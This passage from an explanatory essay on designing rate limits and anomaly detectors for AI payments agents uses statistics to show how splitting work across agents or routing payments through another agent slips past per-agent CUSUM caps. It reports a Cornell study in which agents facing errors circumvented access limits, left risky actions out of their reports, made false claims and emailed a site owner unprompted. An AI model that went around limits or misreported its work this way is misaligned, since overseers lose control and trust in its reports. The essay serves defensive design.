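For the payments agent, the equivalent of the fine is what a thief loses when the company notices the theft. Someone who plans to steal small amounts for a year has a lot to lose, so uncertainty about the threshold may keep them well below it. Keeping the threshold secret won't deter a thief who plans to take as much as possible in an hour, because they lose almost nothing if the company notices at the end of it. To stop that thief, the company needs a hard cap that works even when the thief knows about it.

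Honest users have good reasons to want published limits. An agent that knows it can make 60 payments an hour can spread 480 over the working day and pay the most urgent first, but one that learns the limit only from refusals can't plan. Staff and auditors can also check a published number more easily. A known threshold can also produce visible bunching, as it did in the Spanish tax data, while a secret one might not.

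The company could publish the ceiling and keep the details of its risk score private. An honest agent would then know the most it could do in an hour, while a thief would have to guess how much of that would look suspicious. The limiter should still send the agent a notice when it tightens the limit, even without a reason, because the agent may otherwise mistake the refusal for a fault and keep retrying.

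### Several agents with one owner

A thief can also stay below a limit by dividing the work. The US law against structuring covers this, since it applies to transactions with "one or more" institutions. The card guessers described earlier did this by spreading their attempts over many shops.

Suppose the company runs five payments agents, each normally making 10 payments an hour. If each has a fixed cap of 60, a thief who controls all five can make 250 extra payments an hour without exceeding the caps, or 2,000 in eight hours. With a separate CUSUM on each agent and an allowance of 2, the thief can make 10 extra payments an hour, or 80 in eight hours. In both cases, the number of extra payments grows in proportion to the number of agents.

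Random variations in the agents' payments partly cancel out when the payments are added together. If the workloads are independent, the total for five agents varies only about 2.2 times (the square root of five) as much as the count for one. A CUSUM on the total can therefore use an allowance of about 4.5 an hour instead of 10, with a similar false alarm rate. Over eight hours, this reduces the number of extra payments a thief can hide from 80 to 36, plus a one-off amount that the threshold allows.

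The benefit shrinks if the agents are busy at the same times, as all five may be at month end, because their variations then add up instead of cancelling. A combined total can also hide a problem in one agent. If one agent makes four extra payments an hour, its own CUSUM will detect the change within a few hours, but a combined CUSUM with an allowance of 4.5 might never detect it. The company therefore needs a CUSUM for each agent as well as a combined one.

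Srivastava and Paul list an organisation's total spending and the behaviour of an owner's other agents as useful evidence, but none of the detectors they tested uses either. Their system keeps a separate history for each agent, which works well against an attacker who opens new sessions. But an attacker who can create new agents would get a fresh history with each one, unless the system also links agents to their owner.

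### Agents that go around a limit

An agent that sees a limit as an obstacle may look for another way to finish its task instead of staying within the limit. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University gave agents ordinary tasks, then simulated common errors, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a website refusing access because of too many requests. The experiment had no attacker, and nobody asked the agents to break any rules.

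In 1,297 (64.9%) of 2,000 runs with simulated errors, the agent took an action that the researchers rated as medium or high risk. The agent left about half of these actions out of its final report to the user. By contrast, in 406 successful runs without errors, the researchers found only one action of medium severity and none of high severity.

In the rate-limit scenario, the most relevant one, a user asked the agent to analyse data at a web address, and the site refused the request because of a rate limit. The table shows how often agents running on GPT-5 tried to get around the site's access limits. The agent software is the program that gives the model its tools and instructions.

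| Agent software | Runs with circumvention, out of 18 |
|---|---:|
| Codex | 2 |
| Claw Code | 11 |
| Magentic-One | 14 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 17 |

Together that is 44 of 72 runs, or 61%, but the rate varied very widely between agents. They all used the same model, so the difference came from the software around it. A company that has tested one agent therefore can't assume that another built on the same model will respond to a limit the same way.

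In 14 of its 18 runs in this scenario, Codex made a false or unsupported claim, for example about whether the file existed. Codex looks much safer than the others if circumvention is the only measure, but a user who relied on its report could have been badly misled.

The definition of circumvention includes failed attempts and persistent retries against a limit, but not a single normal retry, so some of the 44 cases put unwanted load on a website without getting past anything. A language model did most of the classification. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the labels they checked, but a model from another company that examined 150 of the runs agreed with it on whether there had been unsafe behaviour in only 82% of them.

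Jha and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models circumvent access limits more often. This was one of five behaviours that became more common with each more capable OpenAI model they tested, though they ran more tests on GPT-5 than on the others. Making the models think longer before acting didn't reduce unsafe behaviour.

Pressure to finish may also matter. In a smaller test, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 behaved unsafely in 53 of 80 runs. A setting that tells the agent to continue until it reaches its goal increased the number of unsafe behaviours from 39 to 52. In the main experiment, one agent that met repeated rate-limit refusals kept widening its search until it emailed the site's owner, unsolicited, to ask for the data. The email tool was simulated, so nobody received the message.

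These agents mostly went around the limit, whereas the people in the tax and structuring examples stayed just under it. The difference probably comes from their aims. A tax evader wants to avoid attention and can accept slightly less revenue on paper, but an agent that needs one particular file gains nothing by making slightly fewer requests for it. The payments agent could face either situation. It can slow down and still get through most of a batch of 480 small invoices, but if it has one urgent invoice above the limit, it can only stop, ask for help or find a way around.

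### A refusal the agent accepts and a limit it can't reach

An agent can get around a fixed cap and a risk-adaptive limit in the same way, by routing actions where neither limit counts them. If the payments agent sends its remaining invoices through the expenses agent, its own count falls. That fall doesn't trigger a fixed cap or a CUSUM that tests only for increases, and a learning baseline may record it as a day of low activity. A detector that also tested for unexplained falls might detect the change, as the detectors in the water plant did by measuring deviations in both directions.

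Risk-adaptive limits add a danger because they can tighten without warning. Under a published cap, an honest agent can foresee most refusals and plan around them. But a false alarm that cuts the limit from 60 payments an hour to 5 at month end suddenly blocks hundreds of genuine payments. Unexpected obstacles of this kind led to unsafe behaviour in the Cornell tests, so the harm from a false alarm includes whatever the agent does in response, as well as the delay.

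The company can reduce this danger by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. A refusal could state that the payment hasn't gone out, when the agent may try again, and who can approve an exception. The agent's instructions and training also have to count a partial result as a success. If the agent scores well for reporting that it paid 95 invoices and left 385 for tomorrow, it has less reason to look for a way around the limit. The Cornell researchers similarly suggest training agents to "exit gracefully" when they can't complete a task. Their experiments varied the model, the software and the user's wording, but not the wording of the refusal, so it isn't clear how much a better message would help.

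Stopping the agent after a set number of steps is a cruder option. Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as normal ones, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer still, so a step limit would catch some of them. But in a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that a step limit also prevented agents from completing a lot of useful work.

A refusal that an agent can ignore won't stop a thief and won't always stop an honest agent, so limits have to be enforced outside the agent's control, as with the agent wallets described earlier. The agent also must not be able to create new accounts with fresh allowances or use another agent's credentials. If it can do either, the calculations of how much fits under each limit no longer hold.

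The company can test both parts by giving the agent more genuine invoices than the limit allows, then checking whether it stops, reports the remainder accurately and avoids other payment routes. Even if 18 runs produce no workaround, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. The company would need about 300 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, and would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model or the software around it.
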